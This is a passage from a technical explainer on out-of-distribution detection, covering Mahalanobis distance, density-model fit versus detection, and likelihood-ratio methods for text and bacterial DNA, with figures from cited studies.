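d(f) = minₖ √((f − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μₖ))

Here μₖ is the average feature vector of class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes. A deviation adds more to the distance in directions where familiar data vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a deviation of 5 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. Ranking inputs by this distance is the same as ranking them by the density of the nearest class's Gaussian.

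Li and colleagues separate two causes of failure. The first is that a classifier may never learn the features that distinguish new classes from familiar ones, so the two overlap. To measure this overlap, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar images to train on. Even with features from their largest pretrained transformer, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might have done better.

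The second cause is irrelevant features, which add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that worked best for a given unfamiliar set, AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals. Choosing the directions therefore requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be, which is the same information that was missing from Bayes' rule.

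A density model that fits the features better can be worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to a ResNet-50's features, then gradually replaced the measured covariances with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As they did so, the fit steadily worsened while detection steadily improved.

A one-dimensional example shows how a density model that fits the familiar data worse can detect unfamiliar data better. Familiar data have mean 0, unfamiliar data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A bell curve centered on 0 fits the familiar data perfectly, and its density gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the curve far to the left ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.92, the highest possible, because the density then falls from left to right across the data. If the unfamiliar data had a mean of −2 instead, the same move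 would lower the AUROC to 0.08.

A few odd training examples can inflate the covariance in some direction, and the Mahalanobis distance is then too small to flag unfamiliar inputs that deviate in the same direction. Guo and colleagues, whose 2025 comparison of detectors appeared earlier, address this by reducing the covariance along each new input's own features before measuring its distance. They restrict the reduction to directions in which familiar data vary little, to preserve the main structure of the classes.

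### Text and DNA

A language model computes the probability of a text as a product over its tokens, so it can serve as a density model unchanged. Because longer texts have lower probabilities, the usual score is the average log-probability per token. The language models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested detected out-of-distribution text fairly well on average, without the reversal seen on images.

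Common words can still obscure the difference between familiar and unfamiliar text. Ren and colleagues compare these words to the background of an image and the rarer, topical words to its content. For a model fine-tuned on medical text, the original pretrained model is a natural denominator for a likelihood ratio. If both models give "the" a probability of 0.3, the word adds nothing to the log ratio. A drug name with a probability of 0.01 under the fine-tuned model and 0.0001 under the original adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is evidence that the text is familiar.

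Ren and colleagues tested the principle on DNA, which a network can model letter by letter like text. They trained on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria and used fragments from classes discovered after 2016 as the unfamiliar data. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a class is new. The ratio removed most of this dependence and raised AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. The best classifier-based methods reached about 0.70. The Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.525, although it had scored 0.942 on FashionMNIST against MNIST.

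The DNA task is harder than the image pairs because new bacteria are often close relatives of known ones. Detection with the likelihood ratio was less reliable for new bacteria that were genetically closer to the training classes.
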